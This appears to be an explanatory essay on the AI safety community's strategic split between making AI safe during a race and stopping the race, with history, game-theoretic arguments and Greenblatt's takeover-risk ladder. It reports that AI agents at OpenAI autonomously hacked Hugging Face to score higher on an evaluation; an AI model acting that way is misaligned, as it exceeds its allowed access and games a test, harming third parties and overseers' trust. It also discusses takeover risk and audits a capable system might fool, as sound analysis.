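# Making AI Safe During a Race or Stopping the Race: The Strategic Division Among AI Safety Researchers

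## What are the two strategies?

AI safety researchers and campaigners try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because they think it could escape human control and that nobody could undo the result. They disagree about what to do. One strategy, safety under a race, is to improve the odds of a good outcome assuming that companies and countries will keep competing to build the most capable AI. The other, stopping the race, is to halt or greatly slow the development of superintelligence, usually by international agreement. Quite a few say they support both.

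### Alignment and the race

The underlying technical problem is alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Developers train a modern system, a very large network, on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals line by line, and then test how it behaves. A system can pass those tests for the wrong reasons. This is usually a nuisance in a chatbot, but the mistake might be impossible to correct in a system more capable than the people supervising it.

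OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers, and companies in China are trying to catch up with them. Each company is ahead of the next by some amount of time, called its lead. If a company with a six-month lead stops because it thinks the technology is too dangerous, its rivals catch up after six months and carry on. The company has lost customers, money and probably staff, along with most of its influence over how anyone builds the technology, and the world has gained six months at most. If two companies stop together with a joint lead of two months, they have two months before the next company catches up. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) also treats a lead as a fixed amount of time to prepare, which a company can use well or badly. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his name for a position he opposes.

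Governments have a similar problem. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a late-2020s scenario in which the US government realises that it has no control over the situation while the race continues, so the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China.

### How much time there may be

AI is advancing quickly. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it as going from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks they can complete, and its original chart showed that time doubling every four months. The models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains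 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI timelines have shortened sharply. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The group uses the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the best human team in the world without AI. Its forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

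They were moved most by METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Others are more cautious. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can handle at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

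So a strategy has to work across a wide range of dates. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (October 2025). Members of the first camp, "Race to superintelligence safely", typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation, China or competition in general, so their own company or country should build it first. Members of the second, "Don't race to superintelligence", typically argue that racing is bad because the result would be uncontrollable, or would bring tyranny, human disempowerment or extinction.

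According to Tegmark, people who want to race safely tend to favour corporate self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while people who don't want to race tend to favour binding safety standards like those governments already apply to medicines, aircraft and restaurants. His main comparison is with drug regulation, under which a company may not sell a new medicine until it has run clinical trials and independent experts have approved the results. He expects that similar rules for AI would still let companies build powerful, controllable tools for science and medicine. Superintelligence would have to wait until someone could design a version that met the standard, and he notes that people dispute whether anyone ever could.

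The division reflects a real disagreement, which Tegmark says most people, including top decision-makers, miss because they think people are simply for or against AI. The 2025 superintelligence statement, a public call for a prohibition, was partly an attempt to make the disagreement visible. But the two definitions don't exclude each other, because someone can forecast that superintelligence is inevitable and also judge that racing is bad. At least one person who replied to Tegmark held both views, and proposed a "camp D[oomer]" for people who think that humanity can neither stop superintelligence nor control it, and that this is bad.

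The definition of the racing camp also includes a third idea, that one's own side should get there first, and the policy preferences add a fourth. These ideas don't have to go together, though they may well do so in practice, as Tegmark says. Another commenter complained that Tegmark had overlooked an ordinary position, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case it fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. That commenter hopes for coordination, as opponents of racing do, but gives some of the same advice as people who expect a race.

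### Two plans and three groups

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply that appeared soon afterwards, describes the disagreement in terms of two plans rather than two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, and then put humanity on a better path so that it can safely build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can work on one plan while hoping that the other succeeds.

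On this account, which plan people work on depends mostly on how hard they think it is to make superintelligence safe during a race and how hard they think it is to arrange a strong international slowdown. People who expect superintelligence built under race conditions to go catastrophically wrong tend to work on Plan 1. People who think a little safety effort will probably be enough, or at least that it is easier to arrange than a slowdown, tend to work on Plan 2. Neither group has a reason to wish the other ill. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* points out that even if Plan 1 is extremely unlikely to work, that doesn't mean it would be bad if it did.

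Under the post's test, someone opposes Plan 1 only if they think stopping the race internationally would be worse, in expectation, than what happens by default without coordination. Preferring a better alternative, such as a world in which the United States spends its whole lead on safety work, isn't enough. The test is useful because a lot of apparent opposition to a halt compares it with something that nobody has secured either. Plan 1 remains vague, though. It includes bans on AI research both with and without a safety project attached, and the post notes that a reader might like one version and think another worse than nothing.

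One commenter doubted that the plans are so compatible, arguing that a person who isn't trying to stop the race has a motive to run faster in it. That seems right about some ways of pursuing Plan 2, but it applies much less to a researcher who studies how to detect deception in AI systems and publishes the results for everyone.

Under Tegmark's original post, a commenter offered another division, this time into three groups. People in one group think that stopping the race is nearly impossible, and so they focus on ensuring that humanity builds safe superintelligence. People in another think that building it safely under race conditions is nearly impossible, and so they focus on stopping the race. The remaining group consists of people who are deeply uncertain about both, and who work to ensure that both strategies get enough resources. This is the combined position, or hedge. (A critic in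 the same discussion at once called it fake.)

Two things have changed since Tegmark's version. The safe-building group now wants humanity to succeed, rather than its own company or country. The groups also now differ over a forecast. Making AI safe during a race and stopping the race are both very hard, and two people with the same values and fears could still land in different groups because they disagree about which is slightly less hard.

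Funders are the most obvious example of people hedging between the two strategies, but individuals do it too. One commenter reported spending time and money promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a halt, while also doing alignment research, usually on the assumption that the race will not stop.

### Never, not yet, slower, pause, first

Underneath these divisions are at least five positions that people often run together.

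The positions *never build superintelligence* and *do not build it until it is safe* differ about the distant future. In the discussion under Tegmark's post, several people argued that the two give the same advice for now, since both require somebody to stop the race, and that even a permanent ban would last only as long as people were willing to keep it. One commenter knew of nobody who held the "never" position; others named the campaign group Stop AI and the writer Émile Torres. Another group, PauseAI, also wants a halt, and one commenter said it regards Stop AI as being on exactly the same team for the time being.

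The difference between "not until safe" and "never" can still matter. Suppose someone's first choice is to wait until superintelligence is safe, their second is to build it whenever it becomes possible and try to make it safe, and their last is never to build it. They will support a moratorium but resist any measure that makes later development impossible. However, if no design ever meets the safety standard, "not until safe" will amount to "never", even though nobody chose that outcome.

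The *slow down* and *pause* strategies differ over what happens during an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) makes a detailed case for slowing down and delaying superintelligence until 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a process in which the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require all frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. AI then improves slowly and in the open, and the more capable systems help with alignment research.

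The alternative, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, is a full pause, in which developers stop making frontier systems more capable. The project's choice between the pause and the slowdown depends on whether the deal will hold and whether building somewhat stronger AI early in the deal would help safety by more than it adds risk. The more stable the deal and the smaller the net safety benefit of stronger AI, the stronger the case for the pause over the slowdown. The two plans are more alike than their names suggest, because the slowdown begins with a pause, and in the versions of the pause that the AI Futures Project likes best, development restarts after several years.

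A pause can also last until a condition is met instead of until a set date, which makes it both a pause and a "not until safe" position. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place.

*Build first*, the position of Tegmark's racing camp, overlaps with safety under a race, and people often treat the two as the same. In Alexander's fallback for a world without a global pause, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can, then stop together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They use very advanced AI to do alignment research in that time, and release superintelligence just before their rivals overtake them. Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalistic version, since in both "we are the good guys" and therefore ought to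 accelerate. Buterin has a point about getting ahead, because the fallback works better with a larger lead. But Alexander's version differs in what the companies do with the lead, and it is a second choice to a global pause. A lot of work on safety under a race, including most of what an outside academic might do, also doesn't help any particular company get ahead.

The letters that authors use make the confusion worse, because what it means to support "A" depends on the source. "A" stands for racing safely in Tegmark's post and for a slowdown treaty in *AI 2040*. In *Against SURA*, it stands for a global pause, a category in which Alexander includes both the slowdown and the full pause.

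### One researcher, several answers

Imagine a researcher called Ruth who works on alignment at one of the leading AI companies. She thinks superintelligence built in a race would more likely than not end in catastrophe. She would welcome a treaty and binding safety laws, and she gives money every month to a group that campaigns for a pause. But she puts the chance of a treaty arriving in time at one in twenty. She also thinks that if her employer stopped alone, the other companies would carry on, so she would rather her employer stayed ahead.

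Under Tegmark's definitions, both her view of racing and the laws she wants put her in the "Don't race" camp. But her expectations about what will happen and her preference for her own employer make her sound like somebody who wants to race safely. Where she works doesn't settle the question, since Tegmark warns against inferring a person's camp from corporate funding.

The two-plan version classifies her easily, because she works on Plan 2 and hopes for Plan 1. The three-group version makes it harder, because her group depends on whether a one-in-twenty chance counts as "nearly impossible". If it does, she belongs with the people who focus on building superintelligence safely. If she calls it deep uncertainty, her monthly donation makes her a small funder of both strategies, so she has a claim to the combined position.

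Now suppose Ruth resigns and goes to work full time for the treaty. She has moved from Plan 2 to Plan 1, but her view on whether racing is bad hasn't changed, and she need not have changed her mind about anything else.

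## How did one community come to pursue both?

A researcher like Ruth can hold all these views at once partly because the leading AI companies and the campaigns to stop them came out of the same small community. It began with people who wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a mailing list of technology optimists in the mid-1990s. Its members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. Around 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the Singularity (roughly, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence) as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was worrying about how to design a benevolent machine, a problem he never solved to his satisfaction. The research nonprofit he co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spent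 most of the next two decades working on it.

### Three companies

In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis went to America to raise money for DeepMind. At the Singularity Summit, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of a history of the company. Thiel invested about $2.25 million, which Business Insider calls DeepMind's first significant investment. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed that the founders hoped to gather the best researchers under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take their time checking everything because nobody would be racing them.

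That only works if there is one such company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that, according to two of Musk's co-founders, he worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Just over two months later, Musk warned that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless it hired the best people in the world.

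Altman's email already contains the argument of Tegmark's racing camp. He gave no evidence that AI was unstoppable, and founding a second laboratory made AI harder to stop.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the effective altruism movement (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), then backed OpenAI with $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder mainly wanted influence. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other member. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's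 sister Daniela.

According to *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI was really getting an endorsement as a safety project. That October the same funder gave MIRI $3.75 million, an eighth as much, also over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

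In 2021 the Amodeis and five other senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also held a small stake in DeepMind, led its $124 million first funding round, which Anthropic (2021) announced in May. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a prominent effective altruist and head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which raised $580 million.

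### Why hardly anyone tried to slow AI

By 2022, readers were regularly asking Alexander why people who thought AI might end the world were so friendly with the people building it. He asked them to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties. His essay explains why most of the AI safety community preferred friendly relations to a fight.

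One reason was the fear of losing an arms race. Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, Facebook or Salesforce would take the lead, and superintelligence might come from Facebook in 2044 instead of OpenAI in 2040. Government regulation could slow all the American companies together, but then China might get it in 2048. Alexander made these dates up and admitted that a lot depends on them. A delay of thirty years might bring enough progress in alignment that even sceptics would pay attention.

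The other reason was that the alliance with the companies was useful, and Alexander called the argument for turning on them "pretty slim, actually". The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Safety research also needed recruits, and most candidates were AI researchers who liked AI research. If safety advocates turned on the companies, these researchers might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to slow down later, as Hassabis sometimes said he would.

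The treatment of China is the weakest part of this. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded really hard, but when he told people who worked on AI policy, they asked, "Harder than the technical AI alignment problem?" He conceded the point. He also reported that when he asked such people what the plan was, they tended to say that somebody else was working on it or that maybe it was a secret.

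Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about the companies, but he had little hope in restraint either. In 2022 he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world a year or so later. He thought restraint by the leading labs would only delay that outcome unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

### Grace's answer

Katja Grace, a researcher who had surveyed machine learning experts about AI risk, replied to all this on 22 December 2022 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She complained most about a double standard. The community, she argued, had spent a decade and a half on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, but dismissed slowing AI because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. She was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, though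 she guessed that it was. Her main claim was that people should think about it.

She answered those who thought technology unstoppable by listing valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and a good deal of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Cloning is her best example, because many countries have avoided it without any explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. The list shows that restraint is common, but not that it would be easy with superintelligence, because none of her examples offered a government or company anything like the power that people expect from it.

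She also thought that people imagined coordination as grander than it has to be. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If superintelligence is likely to kill whoever builds it, then good information would prevent much of the development that a treaty would otherwise have to prevent. Stigma and similar local laws could prevent some of the rest.

Her reply to the arms-race argument uses simple games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units in a catastrophe, and that otherwise the ordinary arms race applies. These are the expected payoffs to you:

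| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, you do better by building if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, and by not building if it is above 90%, whatever your rival does. Between those two figures, you do better by making the same choice as your rival.

Grace stresses that the numbers are invented, and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, you should refrain from building against a rival who holds back once the risk passes about 8%. Against a rival who builds anyway, the threshold stays at 90%, because in this game their building exposes you to the catastrophe whether or not you build too. So people who agree about how bad extinction would be can still disagree about racing if they expect the rival to act differently.

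In a more complicated model of hers, each player divides effort between safety and capability, and half of your safety work also helps the rival. In one example, the rival does no safety work, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and devoting yourself wholly to safety means you certainly lose the race. Doing so is still the better choice in the model, because making the rival's system safer is worth more than your chance of winning. This is a good argument against racing, but also an argument for doing safety research while others race, so it supports both of the strategies the community went on to pursue.

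Grace thought "defection" was the wrong word for speaking up against the AI companies, because AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and have no moral right to endanger it. She argued that safety advocates who feared retaliation should say so, rather than call speaking up dishonourable. She added that most people are outside the AI safety community and have no alliance to protect, so some of them could do the campaigning. She made the same point about countries: if China is the only reason America won't slow down, then China is in a great position to propose a mutual slowdown.

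She found it fairly easy to persuade people. The median machine learning researcher she surveyed already gave a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity, and she had never had much trouble discussing the risk with strangers. She guessed, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab heads would produce a decent slowdown. Ignorant regulators didn't worry her much, since they slow things down all the time without meaning to.

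Grace thought that even if restraint gained only a year or two, as Yudkowsky argued, a year could be very valuable. Researchers would get more done, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can turn quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid spread. She left some objections open, including that it might be better to go fast now and slow down later, when safety researchers will have more advanced systems to study. She doubted that having safety-minded people inside a company would matter much if the company still switched the machine on, but she would "still pay a lot to be in the room".

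### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay appeared. She had already been making her argument in conversation for months, but the release gave it a public audience. AI was suddenly mainstream, and Justen notes that safety organisations were well placed to use the attention because they had been thinking about the risks for years.

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it, and so did Musk. None of the leading companies paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME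 magazine he called for shutting down all such training worldwide, the only kind of restraint his 2022 argument had not ruled out.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it as well, along with Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of companies that the March letter had asked to stop. They could all sign because the sentence proposed no remedy and so didn't commit any company to slowing down. It made extinction a respectable subject for politicians and journalists.

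New people took up the campaigning that the old community had avoided. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office that May. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at an AI safety start-up, founded ControlAI in London the same year to lobby politicians directly. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Neither group depended on AI companies for jobs or access to models, so the argument from the alliance had little influence on them.

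MIRI shifted its focus from technical research to campaigning for a halt. In 2020 it announced that its main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it expected alignment research to fail without an international halt to allow more time, and because the reaction to ChatGPT suggested that governments might listen. Later that year it said its goal was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement.

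Others moved closer to the AI companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. Justen reports that many people around Open Philanthropy saw Anthropic as the cautious company that could do frontier research, set standards for its rivals and warn governments. Many around Yudkowsky considered it hypocritical and thought it was building the same dangerous technology as the other companies.

### Who is responsible for the race?

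In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post that Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

The introduction to Thiel is well attested, but whether it changed the outcome is much less clear, since Hassabis had spent a year preparing to pitch to Thiel and might well have reached him another way. In a 2015 email, Altman gave a different motive for OpenAI, that Google might develop advanced AI first. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, calls the story a myth that spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading narratives that help him. He says one of MIRI's chief obsessions for over 20 years has been to avoid anything that might speed up AI. His account is good evidence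 of MIRI's intentions but weaker evidence of its effects.

The argument resurfaced in April 2026, when somebody asked Bensinger what harm effective altruists had done. He thought their overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure. But he called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster and said much of the movement now served in practice as a source of recruits for Anthropic. He also blamed people around Open Philanthropy for a habit of playing down the danger to sound respectable.

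Alexander replied that the people Bensinger had in mind were quite open about the danger. Amodei had publicly put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Karnofsky had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause. Alexander added that anyone complaining about careful wording should first admit MIRI's part in getting DeepMind funded and getting Altman and Musk interested in AI. He accused MIRI and some PauseAI people of sabotaging every strategy but their own.

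Bensinger answered that Amodei gave his 25% only because an interviewer asked, and that the average message the public gets from Anthropic is what matters. He pointed out that Amodei had described long-term AI risks to lawmakers as "abstract and distant", despite expecting very powerful AI within years. He also recalled that when MIRI privately expressed doubts about OpenAI, people had told it to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis was untrustworthy, and said they were now telling it to support Anthropic because Altman was untrustworthy. In his view, being a bit better than the last company had never made a company good enough.

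Bensinger apologised for conflating Amodei's views with those of Open Philanthropy's staff, many of whom he thought reasonable. Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists.

Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who runs the community's main forum, LessWrong, disagreed about what would have happened if safety advocates had stayed out of the companies. Alexander thinks the race would now be between xAI, Meta and a worse OpenAI, with hardly any alignment research. He thinks the world would have gained a couple of years, but that they would have been useless because people recognize the danger only as it gets close. Habryka replied that the 200 or more worried people who went to Anthropic could have spent that time drafting treaties, briefing legislators and explaining the risk to the public, so that governments would be able to stop the race when they finally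 wanted to.

The events of 2023 partly support each of them. It took a product to get most people's attention, as Alexander's argument would predict. But the organisations that used that attention were those that had prepared for it, and very few of them had prepared to ask for a halt.

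## What is the case for making AI safe while the race continues?

Most of the older organisations had prepared for a race. According to Alexander, the conventional wisdom in AI safety until about 2023 was that a global pause was unlikely, so people should prepare for a world without one. He thinks the community was right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT. But he complains that newer members don't know that anyone ever took preparing for a world without a pause seriously, or think the idea is an accelerationist plot.

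The argument for making AI safe during a race assumes that nobody is likely to stop the race in time, that safety work can change the outcome even in a rush, and that careful developers near the front can do things outsiders can't. Someone who doubts the last assumption can still do safety research at a university, but has no reason to join a leading company or to want it to stay ahead.

### Will anybody stop the race in time?

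News broke in July 2026 that AI agents at OpenAI had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Several OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", including Leo Gao, who compared the coming intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

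That is about as strong a warning as a company can get without a disaster, and the race went on. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) complains that the companies agreed they should slow down and then released stronger models. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, which has the same structure as the ordinary arms race in Grace's games. Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone. The companies therefore want a neutral, government-backed scheme that can verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

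If other countries carry on, a government scheme only moves the problem from companies to countries. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists the most common criticisms of the AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown. The first two are that America would never do it and that China would never do it, and in each case critics say the AI Futures Project doesn't understand the country or its government.

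Not everyone finds this convincing. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* rates a pause or slowdown as relatively likely because the public already dislikes AI and researchers and decision-makers are increasingly worried. It also suggests that China may be more security-minded about AI than the United States. It cites a speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI must be "secure and controllable", though a speech is weak evidence of what a government would sign. Still, in 2026 OpenAI interrupted its own training and its staff petitioned for a slowdown, which few people would have predicted a year earlier. These events make it hard to defend the strong claim that superintelligence is inevitable.

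People who work on safety during a race don't need the strong claim to justify their work. Ruth, for example, gives a treaty a one-in-twenty chance. If, for illustration, the risk of an AI takeover is 7% with a treaty and 50% without one, her overall risk is about 48%. Safety work that cuts the no-treaty risk from 50% to 45% would lower that total by nearly five percentage points, because a treaty is so unlikely. If a treaty were as likely as not, the same work would lower the total by only two and a half points.

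Now suppose she campaigns instead and raises the chance of a treaty by five percentage points. That lowers the total risk by about two points, and the reduction would be the same if the treaty had started with a 50% chance. The value of campaigning depends on how much it raises the chance of a treaty, not on how high that chance was to begin with. So a low chance of a treaty is a good reason to value safety work, but it is a reason to give up on the treaty only if the chance is also hard to raise, as people who call the race inevitable tend to assume.

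Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disputes much of Alexander's argument but agrees that no global pause happens in a large portion of the futures where humanity survives. He considers this Alexander's strongest point.

### Greenblatt's ladder

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) helps in considering how much difference safety work could make without a treaty. It orders the possible scenarios so that each has less political will behind it and leaves less time for safety than the one before. Greenblatt's lettering is separate from Alexander's, and his Plan A is much narrower than the category Alexander gives that name.

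| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and focus on safety |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend the lead on safety, then hand over to AI quickly |
| D | A small team inside a mostly unwilling company | Very little | Use limited computing power to reduce the risk and prepare a handover |
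| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to build political will |

The handover is the point at which people let AI systems carry on the safety work largely by themselves. People would have years under Plan A to find out whether those systems can be trusted with that work, but under Plan C they would have to decide within months, and the handover could be "janky".

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. If he is roughly right, effort matters a great deal. But these are one researcher's judgements, and they can't establish the second premise. The 68-point gap is also between a decade of international cooperation and no effort at all, so it doesn't show how much a dozen worried employees could achieve on their own.

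After weighing how likely each situation is, Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. Only some of that work is technical, because the difference between C and D is whether the company's leaders care enough to use their lead.

### Why alignment might be tractable in a hurry

One source of optimism is how well current models behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most of them "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, would want on reflection over what the median human would want. He wrote the essay to explain why he was still very worried about future models.

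Another argument is that researchers may not need to wait for a new kind of machine before working on alignment. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at a 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, who thought people might build AGI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case, alignment researchers could start work at once on the methods that already existed. This didn't mean they would succeed, since Christiano also thought that nobody would know how to align such a system.

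In an older forum comment, Alexander assumes a fairly gradual takeoff, with about a year in which AI takes months to improve by a whole-numbered GPT version before it starts to do so in days. Under that assumption, developers would get several chances to find a fault in one model before the next one arrived. He also prefers to ask how well the alignment problem would resist "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century", rather than simply whether it is easy or hard.

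A commenter under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed what people still say after somebody has taken them through the whole argument that alignment is hard:

- Models like Claude already seem to understand corrigibility, which means letting people correct them. Perhaps developers could train for that, and avoid making AI more capable than the training can handle.
- AI may never improve so suddenly that the next training run could be humanity's last.
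- AI might not have to be very powerful to produce a demonstration that frightens governments into acting, or technology that makes it much easier for them to cooperate.
- An AI that cared about people only very slightly might still leave them the solar system.

The commenter knew the replies to all of these hopes and was no more than about 75% sure of any one hope. They aren't equally useful to this strategy. The hope about slight kindness is a hope that people would survive if the strategy failed. The hope about corrigibility is more promising, but it depends on developers stopping at a safe level of capability, and developers who stop during a race fall behind.

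In 2025, Anthropic described a more practical approach, in which it would audit a system in several ways while building it. If an audit found signs of misalignment, researchers would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable. This approach suits a rushed developer because it doesn't require a complete theory of alignment, but the developer would still need audits that a very capable system can't fool and enough time for repeated attempts.

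The optimists disagree mainly about time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment is probably solvable but that the current path won't leave enough time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, who had spent about three years on the problem, argued that useful progress currently takes a special kind of genius. If so, extra staff and money won't help much, and even 10,000 copies of a merely competent researcher might not. Mowshowitz respects people who think alignment under a race is close to hopeless but isn't fully convinced, which seems fair given how speculative the arguments are.

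### What people near the front can do

Staff at a leading company can study the most capable models months before anyone else, and can change how the company trains and monitors them. They also have a say in ordinary decisions. Alexander thinks it is almost trivially true that companies are open to persuasion, because they already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings to decide how many resources those teams get.

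The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce risk by spending more on monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but that both are costly. A company with a lead and some market power can afford them, while one struggling to keep up can't. So if the leaders stopped, he expects the companies behind them to catch up and everyone to take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored the post, though Decker says this doesn't affect his views. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he is much less worried than most people who plan for a race.

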